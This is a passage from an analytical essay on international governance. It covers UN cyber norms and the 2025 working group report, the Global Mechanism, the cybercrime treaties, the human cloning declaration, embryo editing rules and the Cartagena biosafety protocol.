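The dispute over "exclusively" was about whether a non-binding text should describe how states behave or set an aim. The United States, Italy, Brazil and El Salvador argued that armies already use digital attacks, so calling for purely peaceful use distracts from the rules that bind armies in war. Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Cuba and China feared that dropping the word would make force in cyberspace look legitimate, and China pointed out that earlier reports by the same working group had included it. Paragraph 15 of the adopted text includes both a call for states to promote the use of digital technologies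 "for peaceful purposes" and an acknowledgement that a number of states are developing digital capabilities for military purposes.

El Salvador, like China, objected to the loss of agreed wording, in its case the list of critical sectors. Its delegation pointed out in the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) that states had agreed a year earlier to name health, shipping, aviation, finance, energy and water. Russia had argued that naming sectors would imply one model for every country. The deletion somewhat weakens norm (f), since an outsider could have cited the list to argue that an attack on a hospital falls under the norm. But states reaffirmed the whole 2024 report in paragraph 5, so the list there still has some standing.

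#### Spyware and the checklist

States disagreed over how the report should treat commercial spyware, which is software that companies sell to governments and others for breaking into phones and computers. South Africa, Australia, Pakistan and France supported safeguards and oversight of the trade. Iran replied that states had not discussed these fully. Russia doubted that breaking into a device without permission could ever be lawful and proposed deleting every passage that implied it could. China objected that the draft covered only non-state actors when states were the main source of the threat. On this point the text became broader, and in paragraph 34(f) of the adopted version states "proposed" safeguards against malicious use by both state and non-state actors, by taking steps to keep the development, sale and use of such tools consistent with international law. The paragraph names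 no regulator and does not require licences or reports.

The checklist might have helped the norms do better on the four questions. It lists practical actions for carrying out each norm, and states had attached it to their 2024 report as a voluntary aid. Britain called it a valuable result of the working group, and Ireland saw it as a tool for building capacity. Russia and Iran said that states had not discussed it enough, and the final report only calls for more discussion "with a view to its finalization". Their objection fits their wider complaint that the drafts favoured carrying out old norms over writing new ones.

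The United States, the Netherlands and Canada took the opposite view and asked the chair to remove passages on additional norms. Rev1 had recommended compiling and circulating the proposals for new norms. The final version omits that recommendation, although paragraph 36 still includes the point that states could develop more norms over time. Each side blocked the other's next step, and the eleven norms did not change.

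#### How much international law survived

Published accounts disagree about how the 2025 report treats international law. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) reports that the chair removed earlier consensus language reaffirming that international law applies. Digital Watch found that language intact but reported that the text left out humanitarian law and human rights law. Neither account quite matches what states adopted. States reaffirmed in paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) that international law is "applicable and essential to maintaining peace, security and stability", and paragraph 39 repeats the point.

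Humanitarian law appears twice, both times weakly. Paragraph 40 repeats the 2021 experts' view that it "applies only in situations of armed conflict" and that states need to study how and when its principles apply to digital operations. Paragraph 42 includes it among subjects on which states gave their views "without prejudice to their positions". Human rights appear in this part of the report only in an old list of possible topics for discussion. Global Partners Digital's strongest criticism is that states did not reaffirm that existing law is sufficient. Paragraph 43 does leave that open by mentioning possible "additional binding obligations, if appropriate".

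The Zero Draft stated that a digital operation may amount to a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. The sentence was later deleted, although the European Union, Britain, South Korea and others supported it. It would have helped a government decide when it may respond with force. The drafts also referred to a resolution on protecting civilians from digital operations in armed conflict. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where governments meet with the national Red Cross societies, adopted the resolution in October 2024. Australia called it an important consensus document and regretted that the reference was removed. Russia did not accept that the work on protecting civilians rested on consensus.

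Afterwards, states interpreted the remaining sentences differently. Switzerland welcomed them as a basis for deeper talks on humanitarian law, while Cuba and Nicaragua rejected any attempt to force that law on cyberspace. Niger signed on to Cuba and Nicaragua's joint statement with Russia and China, but separately asked for closer study of how armies should distinguish civilian from military targets in digital operations.

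The proposal for a separate thematic group on international law divided states along different lines. African and Latin American governments wanted it, and Russia later regretted its loss. The European Union argued that separating law from the other subjects would make the work incoherent. The United States objected that some states had said they would use the group to seek a treaty. China thought it would upset the balance between law and norms. Egypt replied that every recommendation from the group would still need consensus, so no state could be drawn into a treaty against its will. The argument was sound, but Rev2 dropped the group, and Egypt called the omission "very alarming". Australia and the European Union had helped to block the group, although international law was the subject on which they most wanted the report to go further.

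### What the report kept

The clauses least diluted in negotiation set up contacts, training and meetings. Russia proposed the Global Points of Contact Directory, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state names officials whom others can reach during a digital incident, and the UN Secretariat tests the contacts with a "ping" message every six months. Taking part is voluntary, but the test shows which governments answer. The working group also held four days of simulation exercises in March 2025, and in its final report it asked the UN disarmament office to hold them regularly.

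Capacity-building, the UN's term for training and equipping states with fewer resources, gained its own thematic group, regular round tables and an online portal, but hardly any money. Nigeria, for the African Group, and Tunisia, for the Arab Group, wanted a stronger UN role with predictable resources. The United States opposed any new mechanism, citing the UN's financial crisis, and states sent the proposed voluntary fund back for more discussion. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance raised ratifications of environmental treaties more than any other feature. Here the offer of help made the package attractive to developing countries, though Egypt warned that the thematic group would not realise its potential without resources.

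The largest result was the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that replaces the temporary groups. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, points out that states had never before agreed on a permanent UN body for the subject. The clauses that found it do well on the four questions, much as the clauses on the Internet Governance Forum did:

- States had to hold an organisational session by March 2026.
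- The Mechanism meets twice a year, for a week of thematic groups and a week of plenary sessions.
- A review conference every five years decides how it should work.

It decides everything by consensus, a rule that Iran and Israel separately insisted on. Its name is a compromise between France, which wanted a reference to responsible state behaviour, and Iran and Russia, which preferred the working group's older phrase about security. The 25-word official title mentions both international security and responsible behaviour.

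### The Global Mechanism's first year

The General Assembly endorsed the arrangement in resolution 80/16, and the first session opened on 30 March 2026. States elected Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair for two years. Russia did not oppose the choice but complained about the silence procedure that had preceded it, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). The session ended without agreement on an agenda or on leaders for the two thematic groups.

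The first full plenary, from 20 to 24 July, went better, and states adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 by consensus. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that Australia and Egypt will lead the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands the one on capacity-building. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the states arguing that members, not the chair, should appoint such leaders. Delegations made 324 statements during the week. India pledged to pay for the portal, which the UN could not easily fund from its own budget, and Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

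Non-governmental participation is as contentious here as in the talks on the Internet. A group of 42 states proposed that a government objecting to an organisation should give detailed written reasons and that a majority vote could overrule it. Under the text that states adopted, one objection keeps an organisation out unless consultations change the objector's mind, and giving reasons is voluntary. In the first round, governments blocked 50 of 92 applicants. EU Cyber Direct writes that many of them run or study the networks under discussion.

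EU Cyber Direct also doubts that a permanent body will feel much pressure to agree. The old working groups produced their reports as their mandates ran out, whereas the Mechanism's first review conference is not due until 2030. That conference may change how the Mechanism works but will not decide whether it continues. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that a strict reading of consensus could bring back the earlier stalemates. In July, López appealed to delegations for flexibility and said that consensus could not become an endless negotiation over every word. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, so nobody yet knows whether they will discuss particular attacks or repeat the plenary.

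### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the eleven norms, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. In 2020 the British government blamed Russian military intelligence, and US prosecutors charged six of its officers with this and later attacks. Russia denied involvement. If the attribution is right, the attack was close to a textbook breach of norm (f).

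In July 2022 an attack shut down many of the Albanian government's websites and online public services. Albania blamed Iran, and in September it broke off diplomatic relations and expelled Iran's diplomats. The United States imposed sanctions and accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, adding that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical. Iran denied the charge. This is one of the clearest cases of a government using the norm as intended. The American statement also relied on each state's right to decide what is critical, which Russia had stressed in arguing against a list of critical infrastructure.

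In the third case, the United States and four allies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some instances for at least five years, so that they could disrupt those networks in a crisis. China rejected the accusation. The hackers had not damaged or impaired anything, so a lawyer could argue that norm (f) did not yet apply. In July 2025 the United States raised this practice, known as pre-positioning, but states did not reach consensus on including it in the report. Some Western governments may not have wanted a strict rule either. *The New York Times* reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid. President Trump called the report untrue.

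Each of these breaches shows only that a norm failed to stop one act, and the norms may still have prevented others. To measure the effect of norm (f), one would have to know how many attacks governments considered and abandoned, and why, but their records are secret.

A state's reply to an accusation is also evidence of whether a rule holds. The International Court of Justice reasoned in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception within it tends to confirm the rule. At the Mechanism's closing meeting in July 2026, Russia's delegate answered Italy's remarks about attacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure by saying that Ukraine regularly attacks Russian civilian infrastructure, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript. The delegate did not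 argue that such targets are acceptable. Ukraine's delegate said that public attribution and sanctions show joint protest against malicious behaviour.

This evidence is limited too. A government may deny an attack only to avoid retaliation, and would probably do so even without the norms. Quiet periods are also inconclusive, since a state may leave a power grid alone because it lacks the skill, fears a counter-attack or prefers to keep spying. Downs and colleagues describe the same problem with school orchestras, whose good record may mean only that they played easy pieces. The norms have clearly given victims and their allies a shared vocabulary for complaint, but no public evidence shows that they have changed anyone's choice of targets.

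### Cybercrime, the subject that became treaty law

States have accepted binding rules on the related subject of cybercrime by individuals and gangs. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, obliges its members to criminalise acts such as hacking, online fraud and the sharing of child abuse images, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Russia never joined, objecting in particular to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it, without asking that country's government. In 2019 Russia sponsored a resolution to negotiate a treaty at the UN, which the General Assembly adopted by vote despite Western opposition. The resulting UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

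| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: offences | Hacking, interference with data and systems, fraud, child abuse images, copyright infringement | Much the same without copyright; adds grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
| Scope: shared evidence | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of the treaty's offences and of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
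| Safeguards | Police powers subject to human rights treaties and proportionality, with judicial or other independent supervision as appropriate | A general clause against using the treaty to suppress human rights; limits on police powers depend largely on national law; a state may refuse a request that targets people for their political opinions |
| Parties | About 80 states by 2025, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe | 72 signatories at Hanoi, including Russia, China, Britain and the European Union but not the United States; needs 40 ratifications to enter into force |

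The texts of the UN convention and the Budapest Convention are more alike than their reputations suggest. Critics of the UN convention, including Global Partners Digital, say it gravely threatens human rights because a government can define criticism of its rulers as a serious crime and then ask other countries for evidence. But the Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime. The treaties differ more in who can join. A country outside the Council of Europe can join the Budapest Convention only if existing members agree unanimously, while the UN convention is open to every state, including those whose courts offer little protection. A treaty open to all states therefore depends more on its safeguards, because its members cannot choose who joins.

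Those safeguards survived because the committee's rules let two-thirds of the states present decide a question by vote when consensus failed. In August 2024 states rejected Iran's request to delete the clause against suppressing human rights by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. In the working group on state behaviour, by contrast, a determined objection was enough to remove the Red Cross resolution.

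The cybercrime treaties developed separately from the eleven norms. The Budapest Convention is 14 years older than the norms, and the UN convention began as a rival to it. Crime was probably easier to put into a treaty because these treaties mainly restrict people outside government. A government that ratifies one agrees to prosecute hackers, which it usually wants to do anyway, and gets help from foreign police. A binding version of norm (f) would restrict the government's own army and intelligence services, and it would need a way to determine who carried out an attack.

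In its statement on the 2025 report, Russia cited the cybercrime convention as proof that existing law had not been enough, and repeated its call for a universal convention on information security. Russia and several allies had submitted a concept for that convention in 2023. Any government can block such a treaty within the Global Mechanism. But the cybercrime convention began with a majority vote in the General Assembly, and Russia could try that route again.

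## Human cloning: a treaty attempt that ended in a divided declaration

A majority vote in the General Assembly was enough to start the cybercrime treaty. States also voted on human cloning, but four years of treaty talks ended in March 2005 with a declaration that only 84 of the 191 UN members supported.

To clone a person, a scientist would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell, making an embryo with nearly the same genes as the cell's donor. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would implant this embryo so that a child is born. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo and never implant it.

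Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Langlois points out in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017) that people who believe human life begins at fertilisation see research cloning as reproductive too. In their view, it creates a human being and then destroys it.

### The declaration that nobody opposed

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, acted quickly. In November 1997, nine months after the news of Dolly, governments adopted its *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* unanimously and by acclamation. Article 11 gives reproductive cloning as an example of a practice that offends human dignity, and states that such practices "shall not be permitted". The UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration a year later.

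Article 11 of UNESCO's 1997 Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights states that reproductive cloning of human beings "shall not be permitted". "Shall" is rare in non-binding texts. The drafters could use it because the sentence doesn't specify who must prohibit cloning, and the next one only invites states and international organisations to cooperate in identifying such practices and acting against them. The article also doesn't mention research cloning. Hardly any government wanted to defend the birth of cloned children, so the promise was easy to make.

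### Rival treaties, then no treaty

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the General Assembly to take up a binding treaty against reproductive cloning alone. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning law, describes their plan as leaving research cloning for later debate. Spain and the United States wanted a treaty against both kinds of cloning. A committee open to all states met for a week in early 2002, and a working group met for another week that September, but states could not agree on a negotiating mandate, so they never began negotiating the text of a treaty.

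By autumn 2003, Costa Rica had drafted a treaty against all human cloning, and 45 states, including the United States, Italy and Nigeria, sponsored a resolution supporting a total ban. Belgium led 14 sponsors, including Britain, China and Japan, of a rival proposal to ban reproductive cloning but let each state choose whether to prohibit, suspend or regulate research cloning. On 6 November Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the roll call in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Britain, China, France and Germany voted for the delay, which spared them a vote on Costa Rica's proposal that they might have lost. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year.

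In November 2004 states gave up on a treaty and agreed to work from an Italian draft of a declaration. A working group had three days in February 2005 to finish it. In the Assembly's legal committee on 18 February, Belgium proposed replacing the paragraph on banning cloning and lost by 52 votes to 55. The committee then approved the draft by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Turkey told the committee that members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference had abstained and regretted the lack of consensus, but several of them, including Saudi Arabia and Morocco, voted in favour in the Assembly.

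### One phrase and two readings

The central paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls for a ban on all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case all cloning violates human dignity and states should ban it, or "to the extent that", which leaves each state to decide which kinds violate it.

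The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records that two states that voted for the text in committee interpreted it in opposite ways. The American delegate welcomed a call to prohibit all forms of cloning and argued that nobody should produce a human life in order to destroy it. The Russian delegate hoped that states would ban reproductive cloning but allow research cloning where it did not harm human dignity.

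Governments that opposed the text also appealed to dignity. Japan said it would continue research cloning under strict conditions "while fully respecting human dignity", and China promised controls to the same end. Both sides could use the word because supporters of the text meant the dignity of the embryo, while opponents mostly meant that of people already born.

Vague wording had let both sides sign the Tunis Agenda, but it did not produce agreement on cloning. Britain said it could not in good faith vote for a text that others might interpret as a call for a total ban. France, Sweden and China gave similar reasons. These countries could have adopted the permissive reading, but opponents of research cloning could still have quoted the stricter one against them.

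| Text | Who acts | What they do | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration, 1997 (Article 11) | Nobody named | Do not permit reproductive cloning | No date | Nobody |
| Council of Europe protocol, 1998 | Every state that ratifies | Prohibits creating a person genetically identical to another | Once the protocol is in force for that state | National courts; the Council's Secretary General may ask for reports |
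| UN declaration, 2005 | Every UN member | Prohibits cloning "incompatible with human dignity", which the text does not define | "Without delay" | Nobody |

The UN declaration does better on the four questions than its reputation suggests, since it names an actor and sets something like a deadline. It fails because the act is unclear.

Votes on the declaration did not reliably reflect national law. Canada and Norway had banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration, Canada because the talks had moved into reproductive rights and Norway because it saw no merit in a non-binding text. *Variations and voids* lists Denmark and France, which also voted against, as having banned both kinds by 2004. Some governments also changed position. Spain sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration after a change of government, while Switzerland moved from Belgium's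 group to the majority.

### How a disputed ban cost the agreed one

Almost every participating state wanted to ban reproductive cloning, so Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme would predict a treaty containing only that ban. But the most ambitious states, which also wanted to ban research cloning, rejected such a treaty. According to Langlois, they feared it would implicitly endorse research cloning. A ban on both would have required Britain and China to stop research they valued and given them nothing in return, and neither side could easily use concessions to change the other's view of the moral status of an embryo.

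The same dispute stopped legislation in the US Congress. The House passed a total ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate was split between a total ban and a narrow one, and neither became law.

The loss of the treaty was smaller than it looks. No government intended to allow reproductive cloning, so a treaty against it would have been shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure. It would have mattered most in countries with no law on the subject, where a maverick doctor might set up a clinic.

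UNESCO's advisers tried again to separate the issues. The *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008), by members of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts, recommended handling reproductive cloning apart from all other embryo research and working towards a binding ban. In 2009 they called only for "dialogue", but in 2010 they again favoured a binding text. That year Germany and Brazil supported leaving things as they were, and one committee member asked why a treaty was premature when they had thought it timely in 2001. In 2011 the committee's chair refused to put the final statement to a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus, and the project lapsed. The committee recommended a binding ban again in 2015, but UNESCO did not begin to draft one.

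These failures suggest that linkage was not the only obstacle, because governments now declined even a narrow proposal. Many of them expected the old quarrel to return. The 2005 text was also an obstacle. UNESCO usually settles for a declaration when a treaty is out of reach, but Langlois points out that it could not do so here because one already existed.

### A binding ban among fewer states

The Council of Europe had already written the narrow ban into law. Its protocol on cloning opened for signature in January 1998 and entered into force in March 2001, once five states had ratified it. By 14 November 2025, 24 states had ratified the protocol and nine more had signed without ratifying, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Türkiye was the last to ratify, in 2017. France, which proposed the UN treaty, has signed the protocol but not ratified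 it.

A smaller group therefore accepted a binding duty, but the drafters again linked the ban to other subjects. Only signatories of the Council's broader Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (the Oviedo Convention) may join the protocol, and Article 18 of that convention prohibits creating embryos for research. Britain, which licenses this practice, has signed neither text, although it made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001. Germany also stayed out, partly because critics there found the convention's protections for research subjects too weak.

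The protocol also leaves some room for interpretation. When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it understood "human being" to mean only a person who has been born. That reading keeps research on cloned embryos outside the ban. A state that disagreed could at least see in writing what the Dutch had promised, which was harder with the UN declaration.

### National bans and what caused them

The number of national bans depends on what counts as a ban. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated list by an American advocacy group, gives a total of about 46 countries, and press reports in 2018 gave about 70. Some governments rely on ministerial rules or guidelines, as China did in 2004, and some treat the European protocol as law without passing their own statute.

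The Assembly asked for national legislation "without delay", but most of the laws whose dates are easy to establish are older than the declaration. Argentina's president banned experiments in human cloning by decree on 7 March 1997, about two weeks after the news of Dolly. Australia legislated in 2002, Belgium in 2003, and Canada and France in 2004. Algeria banned all cloning in 2008, but it had abstained on the declaration, and nothing in the published record links the law to the vote. Sweden told the committee in 2005 that it was already planning a ban.

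Australia is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the UN declaration had an effect. It voted for the declaration in March 2005. In December 2006 its parliament kept the ban on reproductive cloning, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, but replaced the 2002 ban on research cloning with a licensing system. If the American delegate's reading of the declaration was right, Australia disregarded it within two years of voting for it.

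There is better evidence that the UNESCO declaration influenced law. A 2001 law of the city of Buenos Aires, listed in the table of national laws annexed to the UNESCO report, adopts it by name as a guide for regulating research on the human genome. One city law is thin evidence, but it borrows directly from the declaration, the one that governments had passed without a dispute. Elsewhere, the news of Dolly explains the timing of the laws better than any diplomatic text does. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child has been born, but the dangers to mother and child may explain that just as well as the law does.

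### Edited embryos

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, violated the norm against heritable genome editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born the following year.

International texts on the subject already existed. Paragraph (c) of the Assembly's 2005 declaration had called on states to prohibit genetic engineering "that may be contrary to human dignity", which has the same defect as the sentence on cloning. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention prohibits altering the human genome with the aim of changing that of descendants, but China is not a party. UNESCO's bioethics committee had asked for a moratorium in 2015. The protocols on modified organisms were written for crops, animals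 and microbes.

Chinese ministerial guidelines also barred what He Jiankui did but carried no criminal penalty, so a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo in a woman. China had voted against the UN declaration, but it made the narrow cloning ban binding through its own criminal law, without a treaty. The scandal seems the most likely reason.

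The World Health Organization appointed an expert committee within weeks of He Jiankui's announcement and published its framework for governing genome editing in July 2021. Because experts wrote the framework, governments could not remove any of it, but they had not committed to it either. It includes practical tools, such as a registry of trials and a way to report unethical research, but each country decides what to allow.

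National rules are broader than the international ones. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) summarises a survey in which 96 of 106 countries had relevant laws, guidelines or treaty commitments. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. Twenty-three countries banned laboratory research that stops short of pregnancy, and 11 explicitly permitted it.

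The Oviedo Convention gained its 31st party when Armenia ratified it in October 2025, with effect from February 2026. The United States, China and Britain have not joined. In the United States, a clause that Congress has attached to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration since late 2015 stops the agency from considering applications for trials of embryo editing. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on such editing. Companies have begun to raise money for the work. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had looked for places where it could edit embryos legally, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not proceed unless research showed that the method was safe.

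## Modified organisms and genetic resources: voluntary guidelines and the treaties that followed

The cloning talks failed partly because states could not agree on what to negotiate. On modified organisms, governments had already settled some of that in a treaty that was in force. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, aims to conserve living nature, use it sustainably, and share fairly the benefits of genetic resources, meaning plants, animals and microbes whose genes have actual or potential value. It has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026).

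The Convention is binding, but many of its clauses impose only weak obligations. In Article 19(3) the parties agreed only to consider a further treaty on modified organisms. In Article 15 they promised to share the benefits of genetic resources but left each government to decide how. Both promises led to protocols, which are supplementary treaties that each state must ratify separately.

### From "consider" to "develop"

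Under Article 19(3) of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parties "shall consider the need for and modalities of a protocol" on the safe transfer, handling and use of living modified organisms. These organisms have a new combination of genes produced through modern biotechnology. They include seeds and whole grains that can sprout, but not flour or oil.

Judged by the four questions, this is a poor promise. The parties are obliged only to consider a protocol, and there is no deadline. Even so, the clause did better than the "enhanced cooperation" of the Tunis Agenda, which had a date but no content. Article 19(3) gave the negotiators a subject and a method, "advance informed agreement", under which a country agrees to an import before it arrives. They also had a venue, because under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 28. Adoption of Protocols*, parties "shall cooperate"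 in writing protocols and must adopt them at the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of all member states.

The conference took up the subject at its first meeting, in 1994, and sent it to experts. At its second, in Jakarta, it agreed on 17 November 1995 to develop a protocol. The decision settled whether a protocol was needed, but it gave parties who disliked the idea a limit on scope by focusing the work on movements across borders. The talks mostly left out how countries treat the modified crops they grow and eat themselves.

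### Collapse in Cartagena, agreement in Montreal

A working group open to all parties met six times between July 1996 and February 1999, the last time in Cartagena, Colombia. By then the delegations had grouped themselves more by trade interest than by region. The Miami Group consisted of six exporters of farm goods: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. Most developing countries formed the Like-Minded Group, which wanted consent for every kind of modified organism. The European Union's position was closer to theirs than to the exporters', and a smaller group that included Switzerland, Norway and Japan tried to mediate.

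The groups disagreed over whether the consent procedure should cover grain, whether a country could refuse an import when the science was uncertain, and whether trade law would override the protocol. On the last night in Cartagena, the Miami Group rejected a compromise that the others were prepared to accept. The parties to the Convention have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive matters, so they decide by consensus. Five members of the Miami Group were parties and could block consensus. The United States was not a party but negotiated alongside them.

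Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who presided, suspended the meeting instead of closing it, which preserved the draft and the mandate. After informal talks in Vienna that September, the same session resumed in Montreal in January 2000, and delegates adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety before dawn on 29 January.

By then, going without a protocol had become less attractive to the exporters. The European Union had approved no new modified crops since October 1998, and the World Trade Organization's ministerial meeting in Seattle, where the United States and Canada had hoped to make progress on biotechnology trade, broke down in December 1999. The exporters faced a growing patchwork of national restrictions, so even they, the least enthusiastic parties in Underdal's terms, had some reason to accept a common procedure.

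### How a country gives or refuses consent

The core of the protocol is a procedure for organisms that someone means to release into the environment, such as seed for planting or live fish for stocking. In the text that appears as the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), it runs through Articles 7 to 10 and Article 15. Before the first shipment of, say, a modified maize seed from Brazil to Kenya, the steps are these:

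1. Brazil notifies the Kenyan authority in writing, or makes the exporter do so. The notice identifies the maize, describes the modification and the intended use, and includes an existing risk assessment.
2. Kenya acknowledges the notice within 90 days and tells the exporter whether it will follow its own law or the protocol's procedure.
3. Kenya makes sure that a scientific risk assessment has been done, covering the likelihood and the consequences of harm to wild species and taking human health into account. It can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and to pay for it.
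4. Within 270 days of the notice, Kenya approves the import, approves it with conditions, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the period. It must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval.
5. Kenya posts its decision in the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database that all parties can read.

If Kenya does not answer, the maize stays in Brazil, because silence does not count as consent. Kenya can also refuse the maize without scientific certainty about the harm. This is the precautionary approach that the Miami Group had resisted.

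The procedure does well on the four questions because it specifies the authority, the acts and the number of days. Each party must also report on how it carries out the protocol, and a compliance committee can advise or caution a party that falls short. The importing country's own check is more important, because its officials can stop the seed at the border without a tribunal or another state's help.

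The protocol's depth is uneven by Downs and colleagues' measure. Countries with strong regulators could already refuse modified seed under national law. The countries that gained most had no such law in 2000, and the protocol gave them a right to information and an accepted reason to refuse. Exporting governments took on new paperwork, but for seed that companies sell in fairly small amounts to buyers they know.

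### What the grain exporters took out

Most modified material that crosses borders is soya, maize and other grain for food and feed. It travels in bulk, and grain elevators and ships mix the harvests of many farms. Exporters argued, largely successfully, that a consent procedure for each variety would halt the trade and that keeping modified and ordinary grain apart would be expensive. Importers replied that some of the grain would be planted or spilled whatever its label.

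| | Seed for planting | Grain for food, feed or processing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice to the importing country before the first shipment | None to individual importers; a country that approves a crop for its own market posts this in the database within 15 days |
| Consent | The protocol requires it | The importing country's own law may require it; a developing country without such a law can announce that it will decide within 270 days |
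| Documents with the shipment | Identify the organism and its relevant traits | State that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms and is not for planting |

The duty to ask therefore applies to only a small part of the trade by weight. Importing countries kept the right to regulate grain, so those with a law and a laboratory lost little. Countries with neither lost more, because they have to watch a database and act on their own initiative.

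Delegates in Montreal postponed the details of the labels, requiring the protocol's members to decide them within two years of its entry into force on 11 September 2003. Brazil and New Zealand blocked a decision at a meeting in 2005, and the deadline passed. In March 2006, in Curitiba, the members agreed that documents must state that a cargo "contains" modified organisms if the exporter knows this from a system that keeps varieties apart. Otherwise "may contain" is enough, so an exporter that does not separate its grain can use the vaguer label, although the documents should still list the varieties that might be on board.

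The dispute about trade law ended in three sentences of the preamble that do not fit together well. The first is that trade and environmental agreements should support each other. The second, which pleased the exporters, is that the protocol does not change rights under existing agreements. The third, which pleased everyone else, is that the second is not meant to place the protocol below other agreements. As with "inasmuch as" in the cloning declaration, each side could interpret the text its own way, but here the ambiguity was confined to the preamble, and the working articles were clear enough to apply.

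### Liability, postponed and then changed

Many developing countries also wanted rules on who pays if a modified organism causes damage, but they could not get them in 2000. Instead, Article 27 required the protocol's members to start a process on liability at their first meeting and to "endeavour" to finish it within four years. Like Article 19(3), this was a built-in mandate, but it was firmer because it set a starting date and a target for finishing.

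The parties to the Cartagena Protocol began negotiating liability rules on time, in Kuala Lumpur in 2004, but missed their 2008 target for finishing. On 15 October 2010 they adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress. It needed 40 ratifications and entered into force only in March 2018, 18 years after the Cartagena Protocol had postponed the issue. It has about a third as many parties as the Cartagena Protocol.

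Many of the countries that had asked for the clause wanted international rules under which victims could sue for compensation. The supplementary protocol instead obliges each party to make the "operator" (which may be the developer, exporter, importer or grower) report significant damage to biodiversity and take steps to repair it. If the operator does nothing, the authorities may do the work and recover the cost. For compensation claims, a party can rely on its existing general liability law. Governments may also require companies to hold insurance or other financial security, but they don't have to.

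This result is weaker than the sponsors of Article 27 hoped, but it is binding, and countries that join must have an authority able to order a clean-up. The mandate kept the subject on the agenda after negotiators missed a deadline, but the need for consensus again determined how strict the final text was.

### From the Bonn Guidelines to the Nagoya Protocol

The second promise concerned the old complaint that companies take plants or microbes from poor countries, develop medicines or crops from them, and share nothing. Under Article 15 of the Convention, a country controls access to its genetic resources. A user must disclose the purpose and get the country's permission, called "prior informed consent", and negotiate "mutually agreed terms", in effect a contract on what the country will receive.

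A provider country could write all this into its law, but that law did not apply abroad. Once a sample reached a laboratory in Germany or Japan, nobody there had to ask how it had left the provider country. In April 2002, at The Hague, the conference adopted the Bonn Guidelines, a voluntary text meant to help both providers and users.

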